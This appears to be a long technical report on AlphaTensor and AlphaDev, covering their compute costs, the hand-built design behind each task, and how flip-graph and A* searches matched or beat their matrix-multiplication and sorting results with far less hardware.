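The extra compute used for play improved AlphaTensor's results. Fawzi and colleagues trained one version only on demonstrations and used it to search for schemes for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in standard arithmetic. Its best scheme needed 60 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method and 49 for the full system.

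### What the totals leave out

The estimates cover one training run of each system, but the published results required many more. Fawzi and colleagues say that their main results came from multiple runs. They also trained agents to test transfer between sizes, to handle other operations such as the skew-symmetric product, and to test versions of the system with one component switched off. In total, the paper and its supplement describe at least 20 training runs. Some of these involved much smaller tensors and may have used little compute.

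The searches for fast schemes on particular chips were probably separate from the run in the main estimate. The team ran one search for the V100 graphics chip and two for the TPU v2, with different matrix sizes. If these three searches and one run for each of the two arithmetics all used as many chip-hours as the main estimate, the five runs would total 1.3 million chip-hours, or $4.3 million at the list price.

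AlphaDev needed fewer chip-hours per run than AlphaTensor, but it apparently needed a separate run for each task, while AlphaTensor could learn many matrix sizes in one run. Mankowitz and colleagues report seven results for program length and five for latency in their main table. Twelve runs at the maximum size, one for each result, would take about 295,000 chip-hours, slightly more than AlphaTensor's main run.

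Measuring how fast programs ran required additional machines. In AlphaTensor's speed searches, every actor had its own benchmarking server with the target chip. If these searches also used 1,600 actors, they needed 1,600 additional machines. One test of measurement noise involved 100,000 timings on 100 graphics chips. AlphaDev's timing service never needed more than 100 machines.

Comparisons with other methods also used compute. Mankowitz and colleagues gave their ordinary search program at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev, and ran extensive sweeps to find good settings for the search program. Neither team reports how much compute it used to find good settings for its own system, or on designs it abandoned. The AlphaTensor team, for example, first built a prototype that learned only from examples.

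Staff may well have cost more than compute. The AlphaTensor paper has 13 authors and the AlphaDev paper has 30, although not all of them worked on the projects full-time. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, including overheads, three years of one researcher's time would cost about as much as the chips for AlphaTensor's main run.

### Rebuilding AlphaTensor on one machine

Outside researchers have tried to reproduce AlphaTensor with far less hardware. Diego Fiori of Nebuly AI wrote an open-source version, OpenAlphaTensor, which ran on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of main memory and 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. He described it in *First Open Source Implementation of DeepMind’s AlphaTensor* (KDnuggets, 2023).

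Playing the games was the main difficulty. For each position in the search tree, the program had to store 32 possible next positions, each made up of eight 25 × 25 × 25 cubes of numbers, one for the current tensor and seven for the previous moves. That took 16 megabytes per position, so 200 simulations filled 3.2 gigabytes and a game of 150 moves could fill 480 gigabytes.

Fiori made this fit by storing shared moves only once, deleting branches the game did not follow and keeping the tensors in main memory. Recomputing positions instead of storing them would have saved memory but made the search too slow. OpenAlphaTensor was still training when the article appeared, and Fiori reported no schemes from it.

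Sun and Li got further in *OpenTensor* (2024). Each experiment took about 40 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. AlphaTensor's main run used about 6,700 times as many chip-hours. Since Sun and Li lacked the resources for large-scale play, they trained the network mainly on artificial examples, then used tree search to break down tensors.

Sun and Li also found that the training examples can overstate a tensor's rank. The network learns to treat the number of random terms in each example as the rank, but if the same tensor has a shorter decomposition, the network learns to expect too many moves. They derived a test for some of these cases and report that over 70 percent of the original examples failed it. Training converged faster after they removed such examples.

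The scheme that Sun and Li present multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications, as many as the school method and one more than Strassen's. OpenTensor therefore shows that the method can produce a correct scheme on a small budget, but not that it can find a better one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because OpenTensor also relied much less on learning from its own games than AlphaTensor did. Sun and Li found that their system was sensitive to its settings and that AlphaTensor's published settings were almost the best, so anyone who reuses them benefits from tuning that DeepMind already did.

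AlphaDev should be easier to rebuild, because Mankowitz and colleagues released its network code, its settings, and pseudocode for the game, the search and the training loop. But nobody seems to have published results from a small-budget version yet.

### When would a faster scheme repay the search?

A search saves more compute than it uses if people run the resulting algorithm enough. Suppose a search uses C chip-hours and the algorithm it finds cuts running time by a fraction s. The savings equal the search's compute once the new algorithm has replaced C / s chip-hours of running the old one.

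For AlphaTensor, the fair comparison is with Strassen's scheme applied twice, since that was already available for free. The gains of 6.6 and 10.3 percent on the TPU v2 at size 8,192 mean that AlphaTensor's scheme takes 1.066 / 1.103 = 96.6 percent of the time of Strassen's, a saving of 3.4 percent. If the speed search cost as much as the main run, and an hour on a TPU v2 is worth as much as one on a TPU v4, the break-even point is

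268,800 / 0.034 ≈ 8 million chip-hours.

A pod of 4,096 chips that only multiplied large matrices would reach this amount of compute in less than three months. The search could be a good investment for a company with several such pods.

In practice the threshold is probably higher. Most programs also do other things, and one that spends only half its time on large multiplications has to run for 16 million chip-hours. A TPU v4 also has about six times the peak speed of a TPU v2, and adjusting for this alone raises the threshold to nearly 50 million TPU v2 chip-hours. Schemes tuned to one chip do less well on others, so the savings also have to come before that chip goes out of use. Measured against standard multiplication, the first threshold would be only about 3 million chip-hours, but that figure includes gains that Strassen's scheme already offered.

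These calculations assume that someone uses the scheme. The FalconGEMM paper reports that, as of 2026, production deep learning does not use fast schemes, so using AlphaTensor's schemes has probably not saved as much compute as finding them took.

AlphaDev's sorting code is widely used, but each call saves very little time. On the Skylake processor, the new library code sorted five integers about 24 nanoseconds faster. A trillion such calls save less than seven hours on one processor core. Even at ten trillion calls a day, it would take about a year for the core-hours saved to match the number of TPU chip-hours used in one full-size run, and a core-hour is much cheaper than a TPU chip-hour. Most of the time saved per call also seems to come from removing branches, which programmers could have done without AlphaDev.

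## How much had to be built by hand for each task?

People had to do a lot of design work to turn each task into a game that the AlphaZero loop could learn. But neither system received known algorithms in its main runs, which supports DeepMind's description of both as learning from scratch.

### What people decided in advance

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Subtract one term per move until the tensor is zero | Add one instruction per move until the program passes every test |
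| Allowed moves | Coefficients from −2 to 2, or 0 and 1 | A subset of x86 instructions |
| Network | Three grids that ignore the order of rows and columns | Separate parts for the program and for the stored values |
| Generated examples | 5 million random tensors with known decompositions | None reported for the main runs |
| Symmetries and pruning | Changes of basis, signed permutations, a standard form for equivalent moves | Six rules against illegal, duplicate or pointless instructions |
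| Reward | −1 per move and a penalty for an unfinished tensor | Correctness, with a penalty for length or latency |

None of these choices reveals a good scheme or program, but several include knowledge about the task, such as the fact that a change of basis leaves the tensor rank unchanged. Fawzi and colleagues describe using a short list of coefficients as common practice in earlier searches.

In AlphaDev's fixed sorts, the instructions the designers chose before training probably had more practical effect than anything the search found. Those instructions allowed only branchless programs, which seem to account for most of the speedup in LLVM's library. The number decoder VarInt is better evidence that the agent discovered something itself. Mankowitz and colleagues trained it for VarInt in the same way as for the variable sorts, so jumps were presumably available, but the agent still found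 a branchless program.

### Switching off AlphaTensor's parts

To find out how much each part of AlphaTensor contributed, Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for 4 × 4 schemes in standard arithmetic with one component missing each time:

| Component removed | Fewest multiplications found |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Prediction of a range of results (replaced by a simpler method) | 52 |
| Extra training on the best games | 52 |
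| Signed permutations | 53 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Self-play | 60 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 |

The school method also uses 64 multiplications, so without the synthetic demonstrations AlphaTensor saved none, even with its specialised network, changes of basis and all its other parts in place. AlphaZero needed only the rules and its own games to learn chess, but that was apparently not enough for matrix multiplication.

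None of the reduced versions matched the 49 multiplications known since 1969. The components also depend on each other. Removing each one separately adds 15, 11, 9, 4, 3 and 3 multiplications, 45 in total, although the full system saves only 15 over the school method. These figures are rough, because Fawzi and colleagues give one result per version and do not say how much it would vary between runs.

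Training the agent on many matrix sizes at once was another useful design choice. Without it, the agent needed 49 multiplications instead of 47 for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2. People chose the sizes, but the network had to learn for itself what carried over from one to another.

### Other problems with small tensors

AlphaTensor's designers also tried it on circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying an n × n circulant matrix by a vector normally takes n² multiplications. The Fourier transform reduces this to n, not counting multiplications by fixed constants. AlphaTensor rediscovered this method for n = 2, 4 and 8 in arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers wrap around after 16.

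This required changes beyond a new starting tensor. Modulo 17, both 1 and 16 are one step away from 0, but treating them as ordinary numbers would hide this from the network. The team therefore also gave the network every multiple of each entry as input. They split each move into three, penalised moves that were not in a standard form, replaced the part that predicts the score, dropped the signed permutations and tripled the number of changes of basis. Each size needed its own run. Afterwards, people found the pattern in the solutions and extended it to other sizes.

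A further test concerned border rank, the smallest number of rank-one terms whose sum can come as close as one likes to a given tensor. It can be lower than the tensor rank. Take a 2 × 2 × 2 cube with a 1 in cells (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. Its rank is 3, but two terms are enough to approximate it:

- The first term uses the list (1, ε) three times and divides the result by ε.
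- The second uses (1, 0) three times, divides by ε and changes the sign.

In cell (1, 1, 1), the two terms give 1/ε − 1/ε = 0. The three cells that should hold 1 get ε/ε = 1. Three of the other four cells get ε and the last gets ε², so the error vanishes as ε approaches zero.

For this problem, the coefficients had to be expressions in ε. Fawzi and colleagues allowed 51 of them, consisting of zero and every combination of one or two powers from ε⁻² to ε² with plus or minus signs. The game now ended when every remaining term went to zero as ε did, and the final penalty counted the terms that did not. The team also banned moves that made no progress, changed the network's input and wrote a new generator for the demonstrations.

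AlphaTensor then found the known border ranks of three small tensors: 2, 5 and 10, each exactly one less than the tensor's ordinary rank. This was meant to show that the system was flexible, not to find anything new. The main loop stayed the same, but the team had to revise nearly everything that described the problem to the system.

Even the search for schemes that run fast on particular chips required changes to the network as well as a new reward. The network got two more outputs to predict speed. It also received the full list of earlier moves, because the remaining tensor does not show which scheme the player is building.

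### Sorting six, seven and eight numbers

The number of tests grows very fast as AlphaDev goes from sorting five numbers to sorting eight. Counting ties, six numbers can come in 4,683 orders, seven in 47,293 and eight in 545,835. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, running all these tests slowed training considerably for six numbers and became intractable for larger sorts.

Testing AlphaDev's programs only on lists of 0s and 1s is not enough, although it is for sorting networks. By the zero-one principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every other list too, so networks for six, seven and eight numbers need only 64, 128 and 256 tests. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but not the list (4, 3, 2, 1). A comparator in a sorting network only rearranges the two numbers it compares, whereas a conditional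 move in a program may copy some other number. Tests with 0s and 1s can miss this mistake because the wrong number often equals the right one.

The team proved that the shortcut works again if programs obey an extra rule. When a comparison in one of these binary tests finds two equal values, the source and destination of any conditional move that depends on it must both hold that value. The program can check this during the binary tests.

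AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for sort 3 satisfies the rule. After an earlier step ensures that B ≤ C, the swap move compares A with B and may then overwrite min(A, C). If A and B are both 0, this minimum is 0. If they are both 1, C must also be 1, so the minimum is 1. The rule therefore permits the swap move, although it could exclude other good programs.

The larger sorts also needed three changes to the agent:

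- A graph neural network replaced the transformer. It represents registers and memory locations as points, and instructions as links between them. This version handles only branchless code.
- MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, replaced the original learning method. It learns to predict what a move will do, so the tree search does not have to run the program at every simulated step.
- The agent received correct but inefficient programs as demonstrations.

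Mankowitz and colleagues do not say where the demonstrations came from. If the demonstrations were known sorting networks, AlphaDev did not learn these three sorts from scratch.

AlphaDev's gains were smaller for longer lists. The smallest sorting networks for six, seven and eight numbers have 12, 16 and 19 comparators, or 60, 78 and 92 instructions by Kutenin's formula. AlphaDev saved three, two and one instructions, which is 5, 2.6 and 1.1 percent.

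### Redesigning AlphaTensor for quantum circuits

AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Ruiz and colleagues built for quantum computers, is the most ambitious adaptation of either system. A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of operations called gates that act on quantum bits (qubits). On machines that correct their own errors, one kind of gate, the T gate, takes about a hundred times the resources of a common two-qubit gate.

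After some preparation, each T gate corresponds to a list u of 0s and 1s. The circuit corresponds to a tensor whose cell (i, j, k) holds the sum of u(i)u(j)u(k) over the T gates, modulo 2. A shorter decomposition of this tensor gives a circuit that does the same job with fewer T gates, so the designers could reuse TensorGame. Because the tensor is symmetric, they could also use the smaller set of moves and the faster network described earlier.

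They also added expert knowledge that the tensor does not contain. Engineers know constructions, called gadgets, that implement certain groups of T gates with fewer resources. For example, seven T gates with the lists a, b, c, a + b, a + c, a + b + c and b + c form a Toffoli gate, which a gadget can implement with the resources of two T gates. The game checks for this pattern after each move. The first six moves lose one point each and completing the pattern earns four, so the group loses two points in total. Nine out of ten synthetic demonstrations contained at least one gadget, so that the network would learn to recognise them.

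The table shows some of the results. "Hand-built" refers to the original circuit with the same gadgets, and each number is the count of T gates or their equivalent cost:

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Hand-built, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in a field of 2¹⁰ elements | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
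| Barenco Toffoli 10 | 84 | 83 | 64 | 32 |
| QCLA adder 10 | 116 | 135 | 68 | 94 |
| Grover 5 | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

Without gadgets, the system matched or beat every earlier method on circuits that fitted into the network whole. The last two circuits needed more than 60 qubits after preparation, so the team had to cut them into pieces. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that poor cuts explain the weaker results on these two.

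For addition, the system started from a design published in 2004 and halved its number of T gates. This matched a 2018 design by Craig Gidney, which relied on a new technique. The system had not been given that technique, but the gadgets already contained part of the knowledge needed.

One of the project's most striking results came from a variant of the game that Ruiz and colleagues built just for the multiplication circuits, because the ordinary system had struggled with them. After any three suitable moves in a row, this variant automatically plays the four others that complete a Toffoli gadget. The cost of the resulting circuits grew roughly like m^1.58 for a field of 2ᵐ elements, compared with m² for the original circuits. Karatsuba's classical method from the 1960s has the same growth rate, but the team knew of no quantum version for these fields.

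### A general method or a new project each time?

Much of the system carried over between tasks. Every version uses actors, a learner and a tree search guided by policy and value, and every AlphaTensor version trains on random tensors with known decompositions. Some new tasks seem to have needed little beyond new tests and instructions. For the programming contest problem, Mankowitz and colleagues defined correctness and latency rewards as before and generated a complete set of inputs with the right answers. An engineer who already had the system running could probably do this fairly quickly.

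The quantum version looks much more like a new research project. Its paper has 13 authors. Seven had worked on AlphaTensor, and four came from outside DeepMind (the quantum computing company Quantinuum and the University of Amsterdam). The team needed a new network, new software to turn circuits into tensors, and a separate training experiment for each application. These experiments used 3,600 actors on average.

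Changing the kind of problem seems to have been easier than making it larger. Border rank and circulant matrices required many adjustments, but most were to the rules and settings of a game that was still small. Going from five numbers to eight required a new theorem, a new network and a new learning method. Going from tensors of size 25 to size 72 required a redesign that was possible only because those tensors were symmetric. Neither system offers a general way to reach larger problems by adding compute alone. Nobody has published how many months of work each adaptation took.

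Some of the repeated training may be avoidable. In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt trained one agent on 100,000 random quantum circuits with five to eight qubits. Without further training, it could then simplify a new circuit in about 20 seconds. It also reached lower T-gate counts on average than agents trained on only one circuit size.

Size remained a problem even in this narrow range. On average, the agent did better than two conventional optimisers used in sequence on circuits with five or six qubits, but worse on those with eight, where it improved on their result for only about 23 percent of the circuits. Zen and colleagues had not tuned the settings and used far less compute than DeepMind, so a larger run might do better.

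## Can ordinary search match these results with less compute?

Search programs without a neural network have matched or beaten most of these results, usually on far less hardware. Most of these programs came after AlphaTensor and AlphaDev had shown which results were achievable. The most successful approach for matrix multiplication is a random walk through correct schemes, while for sorting it is a systematic search that discards hopeless programs early.

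### Flip graphs

AlphaTensor reaches a correct scheme only when it finishes a game. The method in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) instead starts from a correct scheme, usually the standard algorithm, and rewrites it in small steps that keep it correct.

The basic step is a flip, which needs two terms with one list in common. Writing u·v·w for the rank-one tensor built from the lists u, v and w, a flip replaces the left side of this equation with the right:

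u·v·w + u·v′·w′ = u·(v + v′)·w + u·v′·(w′ − w).

Multiplying out the right side gives u·v·w + u·v′·w + u·v′·w′ − u·v′·w, and the second and fourth terms cancel. For example, the school method for 2 × 2 matrices adds a₁b₁ to c₁ and a₁b₂ to c₂. After a flip, the scheme adds a₁(b₁ + b₂) to c₁, then adds a₁b₂ to c₂ and subtracts it from c₁. Both outputs are still correct. The same step works when the two terms share v or w instead of u.

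A flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but it produces new lists, and sometimes two terms then agree in two lists. They can merge:

u·v·w + u·v·w′ = u·v·(w + w′).

Kauers and Moosbauer call this a reduction. It also works for larger groups that share one list. If three terms share u and their second lists are v, v′ and v + v′, two terms can replace them:

u·v·w + u·v′·w′ + u·(v + v′)·w″ = u·v·(w + w″) + u·v′·(w′ + w″).

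The search program makes random flips and carries out a reduction whenever it finds one. It moves through the flip graph, in which each point is a scheme and each link is a possible step. For 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph that contains the school method has 272 points, counting equivalent schemes as one, and Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the school method.

The graph for 3 × 3 matrices is far too large to map. Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 schemes exactly four steps from the school method, none of which allowed a reduction. But each step takes so little computation that their program could take 100 million of them within minutes, using almost no memory. More than 95 percent of walks with up to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications, which has been the lowest known number since 1976, but none reached 22.

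Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2 because two terms are more likely to share a list when its entries can only be 0 or 1.

### AlphaTensor's records, a week later

For larger matrices, single walks from the school method rarely remove enough multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer therefore kept a pool of schemes with the same number of multiplications and started walks from randomly chosen members. Once they had found 20,000 schemes with one multiplication fewer, they made these the new pool.

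Starting from the school method, this search matched three of AlphaTensor's five records and beat a fourth. It matched the 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 and the counts for 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 and 4 × 5 by 5 × 5, and it lowered the count for 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 from 63 to 60 modulo 2.

The exception was 5 × 5, where the walks stopped at 97 multiplications, one more than AlphaTensor's 96. When Kauers and Moosbauer instead used AlphaTensor's scheme as a warm start, they found schemes with 95 within seconds. According to a news report reposted on cur.at, this improvement came the week after DeepMind announced AlphaTensor.

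Kauers and Moosbauer also checked which of their schemes could be converted to standard arithmetic. They used Hensel lifting, which moves from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then 8, 16 and so on. For the first move, it replaces each coefficient x by x + 2y, where y is an unknown 0 or 1. The product of three such coefficients is

x₁x₂x₃ + 2(y₁x₂x₃ + x₁y₂x₃ + x₁x₂y₃) + multiples of 4.

Modulo 4, the unknowns never multiply each other, so the conditions on them are linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. If these have no solution, no whole-number scheme agrees with the original modulo 2. This test is stronger than the sign test by AlphaTensor's designers because it allows any even number in place of a 0 and any odd number in place of a 1.

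Kauers and Moosbauer found more than 100,000 schemes that multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications and more than 30,000 that multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 95, but none passed the first step of conversion to standard arithmetic. A 5 × 5 scheme with 97 multiplications did convert, beating the previous record of 98 in standard arithmetic. Some schemes for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix also converted, and these use 62 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 63.

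### Escaping dead ends

A random walk can get stuck. Kauers and Moosbauer found a 2 × 2 scheme with eight multiplications that allows no flip or reduction, and the classic scheme for 3 × 3 matrices is isolated among schemes with 23 multiplications.

Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a way out in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*. Their "plus transition" picks two terms, u·v·w and u′·v′·w′, and splits the second:

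u′·v′·w′ = (u′ − u)·v′·w′ + u·v′·w′.

The scheme now has one more multiplication, but the last term shares u with the first, so new flips are possible. These may lead to a scheme with fewer multiplications than the walk had reached before. This step lowered the 5 × 5 record again, according to Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*. They also proved that, modulo 2, flips and plus transitions are enough to get from any scheme for square matrices to any other. Every such scheme is therefore reachable in principle, but the proof does not show that a random walk would reach it in a reasonable time.

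Another improvement makes the graph smaller by including only symmetric schemes. When the output's entries are numbered with rows and columns swapped, replacing every term u·v·w in a correct scheme with v·w·u gives another correct scheme. Some schemes, including Strassen's, have the same set of terms after this rotation. In Strassen's scheme, m₁ stays the same, m₂ becomes m₃, m₃ becomes m₇, and m₇ becomes m₂. The terms m₄, m₆ and m₅ form a second cycle in that order. A program that searches only for such schemes can therefore store three terms instead of seven, m₁ and one from each cycle.

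Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, restricted the search to schemes with this symmetry, in some cases together with a second one. This excludes schemes without the symmetry but leaves a smaller space to search. They lowered the record in standard arithmetic from 97 to 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6 × 6. The restriction also made schemes easier to lift from arithmetic modulo 2. They used shared university computers in Warwick and Linz. They point out that a 5 × 5 scheme with 91 multiplications, or a 6 × 6 scheme with 152, would have a lower exponent than Strassen's.

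More recent programs also move between matrix sizes. Deleting a row from one of the matrices turns a scheme into one for a smaller shape, and adding the products for an extra row does the reverse. Kauers and Wood used such moves in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) to reduce the number of multiplications for several rectangular shapes. Perminov ran this kind of search on graphics chips in *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025), with coefficients restricted to −1, 0 and 1, and published the code and the schemes. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of schemes, credits Perminov with a February 2026 scheme that multiplies 5 × 5 by 5 × 13 matrices with 227 multiplications instead of the school method's 325.

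### Forty seconds on one chip

Most of the work in a flip-graph search is finding terms that share a list. Earlier programs kept tables of which terms contained which list, and these suit ordinary processors better than graphics chips. Medley and colleagues instead spread the terms over the threads of an Nvidia chip, which runs threads in groups of 32. A single hardware instruction finds, for each thread, the others in its group that hold the same value.

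Their program takes over a billion steps per second on an Nvidia H200 for matrices up to 7 × 7. An updated version of Kauers and Moosbauer's program takes about 7 million steps per second on one processor core for 4 × 4 matrices.

Starting from the school method, the new program found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 in all ten test runs, taking 40 seconds on average. That is about 0.011 chip-hours. AlphaTensor's main run used an estimated 268,800 chip-hours, roughly 24 million times as much.

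This comparison favors the newer program. AlphaTensor's run covered every size up to 5 × 5 and used older chips, and nobody knew beforehand that 47 multiplications were possible. Medley and colleagues also tuned their program for each size. One setting controls how long it looks for a flip before trying a plus transition. In a separate test on 4 × 4 matrices, the program reached 47 multiplications in 2.6 seconds on average with the best value of this setting, but never reached 47 within the step limit with the lowest value. Even if these advantages accounted for a factor of a thousand, a very large difference would remain.

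Larger matrices are much harder. The table shows the average result of ten five-minute runs from the school method, modulo 2. It also shows what Medley and colleagues expect from Kauers and Moosbauer's program in the same time on ordinary processors that cost as much to rent as the H200:

| Matrices | School method | H200 | Ordinary processors | Record modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 47 |
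| 5 × 5 | 125 | 108.2 | 107.1 | 93 |
| 6 × 6 | 216 | 205.5 | 215.0 | 153 |
| 7 × 7 | 343 | 335.3 | 341.2 | 245 |

For 5 × 5 matrices, the ordinary processors do slightly better, so the faster chip does not help with every size. The gap to the record also grows quickly with matrix size, so the records must have needed longer runs, better starting points or restrictions such as symmetry. Medley and colleagues hold the 7 × 7 record, which they lowered from 248. In that search, their program ran unattended and kept restarting from its best schemes, but they did not log how long it took.

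### The current records

The best known numbers of multiplications, as of October 2026, come from a mixture of AI systems and ordinary search:

| Matrices | Standard arithmetic | Modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025, with complex numbers; Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025, with fractions) | 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) | 93 (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) |
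| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 76 (AlphaTensor, 2022) | 76 or fewer (AlphaTensor, 2022) |

AlphaEvolve is a later DeepMind system that uses language models. The best multiplication count for 4 × 4 matrices is still 49 if only whole-number coefficients are allowed. The University of Lille catalogue lists AlphaTensor's scheme for multiplying 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 matrices, which also works modulo 2.

Ordinary search has clearly beaten AlphaTensor for 5 × 5 matrices. For the other two shapes, it has matched AlphaTensor's multiplication counts but not improved on them. The reduction from 49 to 48 multiplications in standard arithmetic began with another AI system.

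Ordinary search has also reduced the number of additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants in the 48-multiplication scheme. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 of these operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced that to 204. They changed the scheme's basis to get simpler coefficients, then used random searches to find sums that the program could compute once and reuse.

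The saving is large because the extra operations determine the constant in front of the growth rate. Applied recursively to n × n matrices, the new version needs about 7.375 · n^2.7925 operations, down from 10.84 · n^2.7925. Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme needs about 6 · n^2.8074. The exponents are so close that the 48-multiplication scheme needs fewer operations than Winograd's variant only when n exceeds about a million, or 10¹⁷ with the first version. Dumas and colleagues also describe versions that first convert the matrices to another form, which lowers the constant to 5.67, but the same technique lowers it to 5 for Strassen's scheme.

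### AlphaDev against random changes

For sorting, DeepMind ran its own comparison with ordinary search. Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S, which replaces AlphaDev's learning method with stochastic search, a way of improving a program through random changes. It repeatedly does the following:

1. It changes the current program at random. It may add an instruction, swap two, or change what an instruction does or which registers it uses.
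2. It runs the new program on the test inputs and computes a cost, which combines the number of misplaced items with the program's length.
3. If the cost is lower than the best so far, it usually keeps the new program. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.

AlphaDev-S used the same instructions and pruning rules as AlphaDev, with at least as much computing power and time. The results depended on the starting point:

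| | Fixed sorts (3, 4 and 5 numbers) | Variable sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, from an empty program | Found no correct program | Found no correct program |
| Warm start, from a correct program | Matched AlphaDev's lengths | Found slower programs than AlphaDev |

The cold start fails because it is hard to tell from a half-finished program which change would help. The warm start avoids this problem by beginning with something any programmer can look up, such as a sorting network, and then only has to find the last few savings.

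With a warm start, AlphaDev-S was much faster than AlphaDev on fixed sorts. It took 0.4 seconds instead of 6 minutes for sort 3, and 0.6 seconds instead of 30 minutes for sort 4. Sort 4 probably had no room for improvement, since the ordinary network already matches AlphaDev's 28 instructions. Sort 5 took nearly 6 hours, against about 17.5 for AlphaDev. If the aim is just a shorter routine for a few numbers, a warm start is clearly the better choice.

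AlphaDev outperformed AlphaDev-S on the variable sorts, whose programs need jumps. In the worst case it explored 12 million programs, compared with 31 trillion for AlphaDev-S. AlphaDev chose its candidates much better, but exploring fewer programs doesn't mean it used less computation.

Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev-S lost because it explored too narrowly. In their map of VarSort5 programs, which places similar programs close together, AlphaDev-S covered a dense region around its starting point, while AlphaDev spread much further.

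However, the two systems also optimised for different things. AlphaDev searched for low latency. AlphaDev-S could not time every program it generated, so it searched for short programs and timed the correct ones only at the end. For VarSort4 and VarSort5, program length is a poor predictor of latency, so AlphaDev-S had little to guide it towards fast programs. A stochastic search with a quick estimate of latency might have done better, but Mankowitz and colleagues did not report testing one.

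### A notebook against AlphaDev

Ullrich and Hack (2025) showed in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that ordinary search does not need a warm start for the fixed sorts. They used A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. Their search keeps a list of unfinished programs, extends the most promising by one instruction, and adds the results to the list.

To judge how promising a program is, the search runs it on every possible order of the numbers and counts the different arrangements that remain. Three different numbers can start in six orders. A comparator that puts the last two in order leaves three arrangements, and a finished program leaves one. This count guided the search better than the other measures tried.

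Four rules keep the list short:

- If a program has overwritten the last copy of a number, no later instruction can bring it back, so the search drops the program.
- The search calculates in advance how many instructions each single arrangement needs. It drops a program if any of its arrangements needs more than the program has left.
- If two programs leave the same values in all registers for every input, the search keeps only one. Ullrich and Hack call this the most important rule.
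- The search drops a program if it has more than k times as many arrangements left as the best program that is one instruction shorter.

The last rule is a gamble, because a good program may look bad halfway through. For sort 3, a limit of k = 2 kept all 5,602 of the shortest programs, while k = 1 kept only 222 but made the search much faster. With k = 1, it took these times on a notebook with an eight-core processor:

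| | Sort 3 | Sort 4 | Sort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S, warm start | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.75 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

For sort 5, the notebook took 11 minutes and AlphaDev took 17.5 hours, about 95 times as long. The difference in total hardware time was much larger, because AlphaDev used about 9,000 chip-hours if all 512 of its actor chips ran throughout. Both searches looked at roughly 6 million programs, so the notebook was faster because it needed much less computation for each program.

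The speed comes from knowledge about sorting. Without the guide and most of the pruning, the same A* search took 219 seconds for sort 3, more than 2,000 times as long. Ullrich and Hack also tried general-purpose tools, including logic solvers, planning programs and the stochastic search program Stoke. The fastest solver took about 0.9 seconds for sort 3, several others failed, and none solved sort 4. AlphaDev also had hand-written rules, but its network had to learn which partial programs were promising.

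### Fast programs of the same length

Because the search takes so little compute, Ullrich and Hack could time all 5,602 programs for sort 3. All have the same number of instructions, but the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, and a plain handwritten version took 6.6. When the routines were part of a quicksort program, the differences were proportionally smaller. Quicksort took 759 milliseconds with the fastest routine, 778 with the handwritten version and 787 with AlphaDev's. For sort 5, one program in a sample of the new ones took 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 16.2 for AlphaDev's.

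Some of these programs may sort lists with repeated numbers incorrectly. Ullrich and Hack tested them only on lists of different numbers, which for sort 3 means 6 orders instead of the 13 that include ties. Although they argue that this is enough, a program can pass the test and still mishandle ties. For example, a program might copy C into a register, compare A with B, and then overwrite the register with A if A is smaller or with B if B is smaller. The register then holds the smaller of A and B if they differ, but still holds C if they are equal. Each of the 5,602 programs therefore needs a test on repeated numbers before anyone uses it.

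The omission does not affect proofs that no shorter program exists, since a program that fails on different numbers is wrong anyway. Ullrich and Hack's proof of this kind for sort 4 took two weeks of computing. They counted only the instructions between loading the numbers and storing them, and found that no program with 19 of these works. The ordinary network has 20, plus four loads and four stores, which gives the familiar 28. A weak search is therefore probably not why AlphaDev failed to improve on sort 4.

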